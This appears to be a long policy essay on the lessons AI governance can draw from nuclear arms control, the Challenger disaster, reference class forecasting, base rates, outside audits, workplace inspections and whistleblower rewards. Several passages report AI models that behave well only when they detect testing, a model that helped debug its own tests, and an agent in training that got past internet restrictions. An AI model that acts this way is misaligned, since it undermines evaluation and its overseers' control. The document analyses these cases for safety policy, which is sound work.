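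Hatz's main finding is that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ a lot. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, for describing a situation precisely, serve as a warning, or widen the range of options people take seriously. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because it saw the plan as a way to make the American lead permanent. Some scholars take this as a warning that any AI plan that locks in one country's advantage will look unfair to its rivals. Others take the plan as proof that governments can seriously discuss very ambitious ideas.

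She is right that a past case can suggest new options even if it hardly resembles AI, since an idea is worth considering wherever it comes from. But a case has to be more similar to serve as a warning. The Baruch Plan's failure is relevant to AI only if rival governments would object for the same reason. That seems likely, though the argument is based on how governments behave and very little on nuclear physics. Analogies can also narrow the options people consider, as Munich and Korea may have done for the officials deciding what to do in Vietnam.

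Critics think the nuclear comparison does more harm than good. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, give three reasons:

- AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas the most important use of nuclear technology is a weapon.
- Nobody can make a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, but AI has no ingredient that is as easy to withhold.
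- A country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even an old one changes its position in the world. With AI, the advantage grows gradually with performance.

They would rather copy bodies that set standards for widely available products, such as the US Food and Drug Administration or the International Civil Aviation Organization. These comparisons are also analogies and need the same scrutiny.

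The second reason matters most for policy. One company in Taiwan dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch manufacturer. Hatz reports that supporters of chip controls see these chips as the closest counterpart to uranium, although they concede that chips are harder to detect and that anyone can copy a trained model. Horowitz and Kahn answer that smugglers already get around the controls, that competitors will catch up, and that better algorithms reduce the need for the best chips. Both sides accept that controlling an ingredient works when it is scarce and essential. They disagree about whether chips meet those conditions and for how long, which evidence about smuggling, chip factories and algorithms could help settle.

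Critics of the nuclear comparison can also get nuclear history wrong. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, rejects the common argument that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses while AI has none. In most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons, she writes, the parties disagreed about where that line was. She also thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The IAEA opened only in 1957, and many of the people who shaped nuclear policy had doubted that anyone could stop the spread. In her view, governments adopted the rules they could agree on, even where stricter ones were available. So AI's lack of an agreed line or an event like Hiroshima is weaker evidence against the comparison than it seems.

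### A test for whether a lesson transfers

Nuclear technology and AI are alike in some ways and different in others, so simply counting similarities settles very little. A better test has three steps:

1. Name the mechanism, meaning the chain of causes that produced the failure or made the rule work.
2. List the conditions that the mechanism needs.
3. Check each condition at a frontier developer.

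The mechanism has to be specific enough that it could turn out to be absent. "People ignored warnings" fits almost every organisation and disaster. It is also best to write the list of conditions before looking at any AI company, because someone who writes it afterwards can easily word the conditions to fit, as Janis did with the Watergate group.

A 2026 forum post, *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, is a useful test case because it is unusually detailed. It compares the *Challenger* decision with the work of Anthropic, a frontier developer. NASA knew about the damage to the O-rings and kept flying. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested that same model, and called this a risk it was monitoring. The post argues that in both cases there was pressure to keep to a schedule, experts were overruled,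 and each safe flight or release was treated as permission for the next. It proposes that no model should help to run its own tests without independent review, that an outside body should have the power to halt progress, and that external evaluators should have at least 60 working days to examine a new model.

The post contrasts *Challenger* with the Apollo programme. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA stopped crewed flights for about twenty months, redesigned the spacecraft, and then reached the Moon. The Soviet Union never got there, and the post says it did not pause after its failures. In fact, it stopped crewed flights for about eighteen months after the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died on Soyuz 1 in April 1967. The two programmes also differed in many other ways, including their budgets and rockets. The post also claims that NASA skipped no steps and never rearranged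 its milestones to suit the schedule, but NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon earlier than planned in 1968 because the lunar lander was late and the Soviet Union seemed close to flying around the Moon itself. Apollo's success therefore involved some schedule pressure and a bold change of plan, which investigators would surely have blamed if the flight had failed.

### The Challenger lesson at a frontier developer

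The forum post combines at least two mechanisms from the *Challenger* story: the gradual acceptance of damage over years, and the failure, over one evening, to pass a warning to the officials who gave final approval.

The table sets out the conditions for gradual acceptance, the process that Vaughan described in *The Challenger Launch Decision*.

| Condition | The shuttle | A frontier developer |
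|---|---|---|
| The same system runs many times | Yes, 24 earlier flights | Partly. A released model handles huge numbers of requests, but a new model soon replaces it |
| People can see the damage after each run | Yes, engineers examined the used boosters | Only for faults that testers or users notice |
| Someone set a standard beforehand | Yes, the designers expected no damage to the O-rings | Sometimes. Several companies publish limits |
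| The people running the programme can relax the standard | Yes | Largely yes, where the limits are the company's own |
| No disaster has happened yet | Yes | Yes, if "disaster" means mass harm, but companies disclosed serious incidents in 2026 |

The second condition is the most doubtful. Lingenfelter (2026) notes in *Challenger — When the System Knew* that the coldest earlier launch had also produced the worst leakage of hot gas past the seals until then, so NASA had physical evidence of the problem. AI developers may not have such evidence. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models can often detect when someone is testing them, and a model that behaves well only during tests would show no faults there for developers to get used to. A developer could therefore avoid normalization and still be in more danger than NASA was.

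The forum post's main example does not meet the third condition. According to the post, no company or regulator had a formal rule about using a model to work on its own tests, so Anthropic had no earlier standard to deviate from. The lack of a rule may well be a serious gap, but it is a different problem, and the shuttle comparison isn't needed to explain it. Another of the post's examples fits much better. Anthropic had promised to define the safeguards for its next level of risk before it trained models at the current one, and the author reports that it had not defined them by April 2026. If that is accurate, Anthropic relaxed its own standard and then kept releasing models.

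Gradual acceptance is also partly sensible, because every safe run is some evidence of safety, but that evidence can be weak. According to the post, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, there was still about a 79 per cent chance that 24 flights in a row would be safe (0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79), and if the managers were right, it was almost certain. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.3, so the 24 safe flights were weak support for the managers' estimate.

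An AI developer has far more runs to learn from. If a model has handled a million requests without a disaster, the risk per request is very probably below about 3 in a million, as long as future requests resemble past ones. That assumption fails when an attacker searches for the worst possible request or when a new model has new abilities, so a safe record is good evidence only about ordinary use of the current model.

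The second mechanism, the blocked warning, also needs several conditions. At Thiokol, a NASA contractor, the people with doubts had their own managers, who had a customer to please, between them and NASA's senior officials. Most people who know an AI model's faults work for the company that built it. They can usually write to its leaders directly, and some resign and speak in public, as one Anthropic researcher did in September 2026. Outside evaluators are closer to Thiokol's position, because they depend on the developer for access to the model and sometimes for payment. According to the post, they typically get days with a model before its release. A rule that lets them report straight to the developer's board or to a regulator would take few resources, and the *Challenger* case supports it reasonably well.

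The *Challenger* launch was also one decision with a known list of required approvers, whereas a developer releases a model in stages, and different people may decide on each. A direct line to "the final approver" might reach someone who can stop only the public release, months after the company's own staff began relying on the model. The rule has to name each decision it covers, starting with internal use.

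The last condition is that the people in charge would have acted on the warning, as NASA's launch director said they would have. The forum post describes a different situation at Anthropic, which publishes its safety researchers' concerns and goes ahead with releases anyway. If that is right, the warnings have reached both the company's leaders and the public, and better channels for bad news would change little. That looks more like the Bay of Pigs, where Kennedy heard much of the case against the invasion and still approved it. Anyone who proposes an outside body with the power to halt a release should argue from cases like this, and would then have to show that leaders were wrong to go ahead, which a published list of concerns doesn't prove.

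A rule can be a good idea even if the lesson cited for it fails this test. Independent review of a model's tests makes sense whether or not anyone at NASA got used to damaged O-rings. A lesson that passes the test can also stop applying later. Hatz found that earlier works mostly used comparisons from the 1940s, while more recent ones often use later treaties and regulators, and she suggests that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it. For example, the answer to whether AI companies had yet lost control of a model changed between 2024 and September 2026.

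## Base rates and what many failures teach

A lesson that passes the transfer test shows that an AI company could fail in the same way as NASA, but not how likely that is. To estimate the likelihood, a designer needs a base rate. Planners and engineers have used base rates for decades, and their experience shows that base rates are useful but that people easily count the wrong cases.

### Forecasting from similar cases

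A team planning a new railway usually estimates the cost by adding up the tunnels, the track and the stations. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the inside view. They argued in 1979 that it makes people too optimistic, because planners concentrate on their own project and ignore how similar ones turned out. The outside view starts from those similar projects. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large projects, applied the idea to public works, as Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reference class forecasting*. The method has three steps:

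1. Find a group of finished projects that resemble the new one.
2. Work out the spread of their results, such as how far each went over budget.
3. Place the new project within that spread and adjust its estimate.

For rail projects, Flyvbjerg calculated that planners should add 40 per cent to their estimate to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 68 per cent to cut the chance of an overrun to one in ten. If engineers price a line at £1 billion, a cautious government would set aside £1.68 billion, even without knowing what will go wrong.

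Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagreed about how much the method can help when planners deliberately understate costs to win funding. Flyvbjerg thought it had little potential there. Kahneman thought it would work if an independent agency did the checking, because past results don't depend on the planners' motives. The same question arises for AI, since a company that understates the risks of its systems may be making an honest mistake or trying to sell a product.

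Jung Eun Park's *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (2021) examines how well reference class forecasting worked in Britain, which made it compulsory for large government projects in 2003. An earlier government study of 50 large projects had found an average overrun of 38 per cent. Among 39 transport projects approved after the change, the average was 5 per cent. Some of that improvement probably had other causes, since the earlier study covered public projects in general, not just transport, and 68 American transport projects that didn't use the method overran by only 8 per cent.

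The share of projects that stayed within budget is a fairer comparison, because the two countries had set different targets. British planners aimed for 50 per cent and achieved 62, while American planners aimed for 70 per cent and achieved 53. Chance alone would produce a British result at least that far above target about one time in ten, so the evidence that they beat it is weak. The American shortfall is much too large to be due to chance. Park could not include cancelled projects, which were often the worst, or cost rises before the final design. British projects still ranged from 58 per cent under budget to 176 per cent over, so the method improved the average without making individual projects predictable.

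Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 studies of the method and found mostly favourable results. In one Danish megaproject, however, it did not make the cost estimates more accurate. A study of 57 dams financed by the World Bank found that the method would have stopped some bad dams but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain. A regulator who delayed every AI release because similar technologies had often gone wrong might likewise delay good releases along with bad ones, with no overall gain.

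### The shuttle's odds

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Presidential Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman (1986) examined why NASA's managers and engineers disagreed so widely about the risk of losing a shuttle. If the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

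A base rate was available for solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the shuttle's boosters. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. Each shuttle used two boosters, which doubled the risk.

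NASA officials replied that the count came from rockets without crews, and that the chance of success with a crew aboard was "necessarily very close to 1.0". The dispute was about the reference class, and NASA had a point, because people do take more care when lives are at stake. Over the whole programme, one booster in 270 failed, a lower rate than Feynman expected but far higher than 1 in 100,000.

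Two of the space shuttle's 135 missions, or about 1 in 68, ended in disaster, according to The Planetary Society's *Space Shuttle, the World's First Reusable Spacecraft*.

| Estimated risk per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of exactly two losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 0.001 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 1.35 | About 24% |

The record is roughly 260,000 times more probable if the engineers were right than if the managers were. But two losses are too few to determine the true rate precisely, and an average risk anywhere from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19 would fit the record reasonably well.

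The average also hides large changes over time. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at different dates. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and it fell sharply only after the two accidents exposed them. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report that this method puts the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12. At that rate, the chance of 24 safe flights before *Challenger* was about 12 per cent. The recalculation may overstate the early risk, since the analysts already knew which parts had failed.

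Benjamin and colleagues also estimate that the risk just before the *Challenger* flight was about five times what a detailed study at the time would have predicted. Such studies add up the ways a machine can fail, but leave out those that nobody has thought of or taken seriously. The first full study of this kind for nuclear reactors put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Three core melts have since occurred in about 15,000 years of reactor operation, a rate of 1 in 5,000 per reactor per year. Two of them happened in the first 4,000 years, when the rate was ten times the prediction. Only the accident at Fukushima came from a kind of event the study had covered.

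The reactor figures rest on just three accidents, but Cross and Vesely note in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new rockets have also failed significantly more often in their early flights than risk models predicted. If an AI company's safety analysis estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, applying the reactor factors of 4 to 10 would raise the estimate to between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 1,000. AI developers know less about how their systems fail than reactor engineers know about theirs, so the right factor may well be larger.

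Small risks also add up. After *Columbia* was lost on the 113th shuttle flight, Scientific American's *Editor's Commentary* calculated that NASA's later estimate of a 1 in 145 risk per flight implied about a 55 per cent chance of losing a shuttle within 113 flights.

### Learning from hundreds of failures

Counting can also show whether organisations improve after they fail. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) modelled how an organisation's earlier successes and failures affected the chance that its next orbital launch would fail. Their data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, including 426 failures, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again, while earlier successes brought little improvement. Madsen and Desai also estimated that, after a year, organisations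 kept 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from successes.

Their explanation is that failure makes people investigate. The year before *Columbia* was lost, foam broke off during a launch of the shuttle *Atlantis*. *Atlantis* returned safely, and NASA did little about the foam. After *Columbia*, investigators went through 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports Desai's advice to study small failures and near misses rather than wait for a disaster.

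Similar patterns appear in transport. Desai points to earlier research in which older airlines, with more experience of failure, had fewer accidents. This could partly be survivorship bias, since an airline with a terrible record may close before it becomes old. *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes* (Dahlin and Baum, 2007) analysed the accident costs of the largest American freight railways from 1975 to 2001. When a railway's accident rate was far from the level it aimed for, it benefited less from its own experience and more from that of other railways.

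In a later chapter, *My Accident or Yours?*, Dahlin and Baum describe four ways a company can learn from accidents. It can analyse its own accidents, copy how others responded to theirs, adopt the recommendations of outside investigators, or follow rules that regulators write after studying accidents across the whole system. The last two depend on an agency that collects records from every company.

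Some of this evidence has a serious problem. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) simulated sets of 1,000 random events, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure. There was no learning to detect, yet the kind of model used in the launch study usually showed past failures making later ones less likely. A run of successes can only end with a failure, so within each run the failure comes when the count of successes is highest. This makes successes appear to raise the risk. Because the overall risk is flat, the model offsets that apparent rise by estimating that each failure lowers the risk.

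Bennett and Snyder next studied 111,719 American liver transplants. The usual model again seemed to show learning from failure, but the effect was only about half as strong as in random data. They also tested whether a death made the next few operations safer, and found little sign that it did. After a patient died within a day of surgery, the risk for the next patient at the same hospital was about 0.7 percentage points higher, against a normal risk of about 1.1 per cent. They say this doesn't necessarily refute the earlier studies, which differ from the standard model in various ways. But the figures of 89 and 34 per cent come from the suspect type of model, so a designer should not rely on them.

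The shuttle is better evidence that people can learn from failures. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after *Challenger* cut the risk by about 40 per cent, and the changes after *Columbia* cut it by about 35 per cent. These figures come from a model of the shuttle, not a count of past failures, so they avoid the problem with random data.

Defenders of fiasco lessons can fairly cite this, because in both cases close study of a single famous accident made later flights safer. But the lesson applied to the same machine that had failed. NASA changed its own booster joints and did not have to guess whether a rule would carry over to another industry.

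A long series of failures is more useful for general questions, because it gives a failure rate precise enough to compare. The 426 failures in about 4,600 launches give a rate of 9.3 per cent, plus or minus 0.8, whereas the shuttle's two losses are consistent with a rate anywhere from 1 in 550 to 1 in 19. Frequent failures also make it possible to tell fairly quickly whether a remedy worked. If engineers fixed a fault that spoiled one launch in ten, 50 launches without a recurrence would be strong evidence that the fix had worked, but 50 years without a repeat of a one-in-a-thousand-years accident would be almost no evidence that its remedy had.

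### Which cases resemble AI

The choice of reference class can greatly change the base rate, even in a field with good records. *51 Years of Space Launches and Failures* counts 419 failures among nearly 5,000 orbital launches, or 8.5 per cent. Medium-sized rockets failed about 7 per cent of the time and small ones 14 per cent. The largest, the American Saturn V and the Soviet N-1, failed in 5 of 17 launches.

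AI has no obvious class at all. The table lists some candidates.

| Class | Bad event | How often | Why the class may not fit AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | Core melt | 1 in 5,000 per year of operation | Reactors change slowly, and engineers understand the physics |
| Orbital launches | Failed launch | About 1 in 12 | A failure is obvious at once and usually destroys only the rocket and its cargo |
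| Software | Any fault after release | Nearly every large program | Most faults do little harm and a later update can fix them |
| Approved drugs | Withdrawal, or a new serious warning | Withdrawals are rare, new warnings much more common | Drugs go through long trials on people before sale |
| Earlier AI models | Mass harm | None so far | Earlier models were less capable |

Suppose an official expects 20 major AI releases next year. If each carried the same risk as a year of running a nuclear reactor, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 0.4 per cent. If each were as likely to fail as an orbital launch, the chance would be about 83 per cent. These are extremes, since a lost satellite is not a catastrophe, but they show that the choice of reference class can matter more than any later calculation.

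Planners of fusion power stations have the same difficulty, because nobody has ever built one. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a proposal to compare them with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. For AI, this would mean using the early records of difficult technologies, not their averages once mature. In its first year, the American Thor rocket failed in five of ten launches. Engineers later built the Delta rocket from Thor, replacing the parts that had proved unreliable, and Delta's early launches failed much less often.

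An official might take a base rate for AI from "new and complex technologies", but a company could choose "well-tested software" with equal confidence. The official can reduce the temptation to pick whichever class gives a convenient rate by choosing one for a stated reason before looking up its rate, then trying a second class. If a rule makes sense under both rates, it doesn't matter much which class is right.

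### What an absence of disasters proves

Someone who thinks AI belongs in its own reference class can point out that companies have released many models without a disaster. Statisticians judge such records with a shortcut called the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below 3 divided by n.

The rule follows from simple probability. If each release has a risk p of failure, the chance that n releases all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest risk that still fits the record is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is about 3/n when p is small.

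A company with 40 releases and no disaster can claim only that its risk is probably below 3/40, or 7.5 per cent, per release. If the risk were 7.5 per cent, the chance of 40 clean releases would be about 4 per cent, and if it were 1 per cent, the chance would be 67 per cent. The 7.5 per cent figure is an upper limit, and the true risk may be close to zero, but the company would need about 3,000 clean releases to show that it was below 1 in 1,000.

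The rule also assumes that every release carries the same risk and that the results are independent, and AI releases meet neither condition. Each new model can usually do more than the last, so older releases are weak evidence about the next one. If only the latest five resemble it, the exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 45 per cent. Models from one company also share training methods and safeguards, so a single hidden flaw could affect them all, and 40 releases may provide far less evidence than 40 independent tests. Some harms also take time to appear. But developers fix faults as they go, which would make the newest release safer than one would infer from the older ones.

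Feynman objected to NASA's reasoning on similar grounds. He wrote that surviving the first shot in Russian roulette is "little comfort for the next". He also thought the safe flights had provided plenty of information, because the O-rings had come back damaged. Near misses like these are much more common than disasters, so an industry can learn from them long before a disaster happens.

### The AI industry's own record

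Incidents at AI companies should form the closest reference class. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather reports of harm, mostly from the press. Reporters notice harms to the public, but a fault that a company finds internally becomes known only if the company or an employee discloses it. These collections also do not show how many systems ran without trouble. If the number of reports doubles in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or journalists may be paying more attention.

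OpenAI disclosed some of its failures in 2026. In August it paused part of its training for two weeks. On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models while it checked its fix and tested for other weaknesses, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company will no longer let its frontier models reach the internet during training.

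We cannot calculate a failure rate from OpenAI's two pauses within five weeks, because OpenAI has not published how many comparable training runs went well. The pauses are also a poor basis for ranking companies, since a rival with no announced pauses may be safer, or it may have missed its incidents or kept them quiet. If the public punishes only the companies that disclose, it will repeat the mistake made over HIV-infected blood, when the scandal was in France even though Spain had a worse record.

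According to OpenAI's account, its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The company conceded that the incident had exposed a gap in its controls. Developers could count how often such assumptions turn out to be false. If a company relied on 50 of them in a year and three failed, an inspector would have a rough rate to apply to the next safety case, much as the reactor figures show how far early risk studies fell short. Developers could make this count without a disaster, and it would include the assumptions that held, giving it the denominator that press reports lack.

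Accounts by former staff are harder to count. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson saw up close how the company judged its own safety, so his account deserves attention, and the company has an interest in denying it. But people who resign in protest are not typical of a company's staff, and a dozen similar statements would still leave out everyone who stayed and everyone who left quietly. An anonymous survey of current and former staff at several companies would show whether his experience was common.

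## What comparisons of institutions show about measures proposed for AI

The AI industry has not kept careful records for long enough to show which rules make its companies safer. For decades, other industries have used some of the measures now proposed for frontier developers, including outside audits, inspections and whistleblower protection. Comparisons of similar companies under different arrangements support some of the lessons that reformers draw from fiascos, but the details of a measure, such as who pays the auditor, can matter more than whether it exists.

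### Comparing real alternatives

In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz complained that writers on public policy usually compared an imperfect institution with an ideal one. He called this the nirvana approach, as Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) explains, and argued for comparing real arrangements with each other instead. In a passage that the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) quotes, he named three fallacies that the nirvana approach encourages. All three can easily occur in proposals for AI:

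- **The grass is always greener.** A company's own testers missed a fault, so a government inspector would have caught it.
- **The free lunch.** Outside review makes releases safer, and nobody counts the delay or the engineers' time.
- **The people could be different.** Auditors will report honestly because that is their job, even if honest reports lose them clients.

Fiasco stories especially encourage the first of these, because they describe in detail how the existing arrangement failed, while the proposed replacement has not been tried and so has no failures to describe.

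Komesar, a legal scholar, argued in *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994) that choosing an institution matters as much as choosing a goal. He considers the market, the political process and the courts, the three candidates, all complex and imperfect. Two people who want fewer dangerous AI releases might therefore disagree about whether to rely on customers, a regulator or lawsuits after harm occurs.

Comparing institutions is easier to recommend than to do. Cole (2013) notes that Demsetz himself sometimes analysed a single institution while claiming to compare several. Shaffer (2013) argues that such comparisons are empty unless someone studies how real institutions work in particular settings.

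### Where the measures stand in AI law

By December 2026, two sets of rules covered most of the measures. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It followed much of the advice of Bommasani and colleagues, who had recommended whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and incident reports. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and its timetable allowed the European Commission to fine them from August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. New York's governor signed a law similar to California's, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, to take effect in January 2027.

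| Measure | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and its code |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but need not hire any | The code asks for outside evaluations of the riskiest models, with exceptions |
| Inspections | None | The Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it |
| Whistleblowing | No retaliation against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and an anonymous internal channel at large developers | Legal protection for people who report breaches of the Act |
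| Independent boards | No requirement | The code asks for a board committee or independent body to oversee the risks |
| Reports after incidents | To the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days | To the Commission's AI Office |

### Outside audits

People who read about a company that hid its faults are likely to recommend an outside auditor. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, tried this with pollution. In 1996 its High Court, which thought government inspections were failing, ordered the plants most likely to pollute to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules otherwise looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

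Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. They left about half the plants under the old rules and made four changes for the rest, which they chose at random:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900. Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 on average, which was less than a proper audit cost.
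3. Staff from independent engineering colleges rechecked one in five readings, without warning.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges recheck some plants audited under the old rules, which showed how bad those audits were. The table gives the results for soot and dust from boiler chimneys.

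| Plants under the old rules | Auditors' readings | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Just within the legal limit (75–100 per cent of it) | 73% | 19% |
| Over the limit | 7% | 59% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80 per cent, to roughly one reading in twenty. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants covered by the new rules. Those plants also polluted less six months after the last audits, when their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants.

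This is unusually strong evidence, because the trial tracked the reform's effects from auditors' incentives through to pollution. It also refines the fiasco lesson considerably, because plants in Gujarat already had certified outside auditors, who falsely reassured the regulator. However, Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show which mattered most. They suspect that the changes depend on each other. Rechecks alone, for example, would do little if plants could still choose lenient auditors.

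The results probably also depended on the regulator's willingness to punish. In the year before the trial, the authorities had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Companies would have much less reason to change if the regulator never acted on honest reports.

AI developers often pick the outside evaluators of their models, as plants in Gujarat once picked their auditors. California's vetoed 2024 bill would have required yearly outside audits, and Bommasani and colleagues reported in 2025 that New York and Illinois were considering bills with the same requirement. The Gujarat trial suggests that a law should also specify who picks the auditor and who checks the auditor's work.

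Rechecking would be easier for AI than for pollution in one respect. A plant's emissions change from week to week, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second team to run the same tests on. But if the model behaves well only when it detects a test, both teams will get the same wrong answer. Random assignment also needs enough qualified firms with no ties to the developer. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and far fewer firms can test the most capable AI models.

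### Inspections

The effect of government workplace inspections is hard to measure because accidents or complaints often prompt them. Suppose a factory averages five injuries a year but has ten in one bad year. If an inspector then visits and injuries return to five the next year, the visit appears to have halved them. Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones has the opposite bias and makes inspections look less effective than they are, because inspectors go where the problems are.

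Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not inspected. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent relative to the comparison group. The improvement lasted at least five years.

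The researchers also looked for harm to the companies. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Employment was 2.7 per cent higher at the inspected firms, with a margin of error from −0.5 to 5.8 per cent, so large job losses are very unlikely. The evidence on sales is weaker, because the margin of error ranges from a fall of 8.4 per cent to a rise of 8.8 per cent.

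Levine (2012) slightly overstated the strength of the evidence in telling a congressional subcommittee that the team had analysed the inspections as scientists analyse a clinical trial. The Department of Labor rated the evidence as moderate because the researchers could not see the full list from which the inspection agency had drawn workplaces, and had to find similar ones for comparison. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip workplaces on the list. But injuries had followed similar trends in the inspected and comparison workplaces before the inspections, so the result is probably about right.

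The data support inspections, which a reformer who starts from a single terrible accident would also ask for. They also show that inspections help at workplaces the agency chose by lottery rather than in response to an accident. But a reduction of 9.4 per cent is modest. The story of an accident that an inspector could have prevented may lead people to expect that inspections prevent most accidents, and these inspections prevented far fewer.

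One of two warnings in Levine's testimony that apply to AI is about records. Inspectors often find that a company has been logging too few injuries, so the official count can rise after a visit even if the workplace has become safer. In the late 1980s the agency's federal counterpart fined a few large manufacturers millions of dollars for poor records, and reported injury rates at very large plants more than doubled. Levine's team therefore used insurance claims instead of company logs. When the law first requires AI companies to report incidents, a sharp rise in reports may mean only that the companies have started to count properly.

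Comparisons can also mislead when a scheme is voluntary. Members of a federal safety programme had injury rates far below the average for their industries, but a low injury rate was a condition of joining. The same problem will affect any study of the European code of practice, because developers that sign may already be more careful than those that don't.

AI law has little like California's lottery for workplace inspections. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself, but neither it nor any American state is required to inspect developers at random. Levine's study also could not measure whether the threat of inspection made uninspected workplaces more careful. That effect might matter more than the inspections themselves in AI, where perhaps a dozen developers would each expect a visit sooner or later.

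### Whistleblowers

The best-known story about corporate whistleblowing comes from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Sherron Watkins, a vice-president, had warned its chairman about the accounts, and she became famous as the Enron whistleblower. The obvious lesson was to protect employees like her, and Congress did so in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, collected 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who had started the chain of events that exposed the alleged fraud. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*.

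Employees exposed only 17 per cent of the frauds, but that was more than journalists (13 per cent), industry regulators (13 per cent), auditors (10 per cent) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7 per cent), whose job is to police the stock market. Dyck and colleagues attribute this to access to information. Employees and industry regulators often learn of a fraud in the course of ordinary work, while outsiders have to search for it.

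Employees who spoke up usually suffered for it. They stayed anonymous in 45 per cent of the cases they exposed. Where employees were named, 82 per cent of cases involved claims that the employee had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. The researchers found no evidence that the legal protections introduced in 2002 had any effect.

Financial rewards appear to have worked better. When a company defrauds the American government, a person who reports it can receive 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. Successful claimants in the sample collected $46.7 million on average. Such rewards are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds there, compared with 14 per cent in other industries, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for other features of the industries. In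 a later summary, Dyck and colleagues recommended extending rewards to other kinds of corporate fraud, and saw no sign that rewards had produced too many frivolous claims in healthcare.

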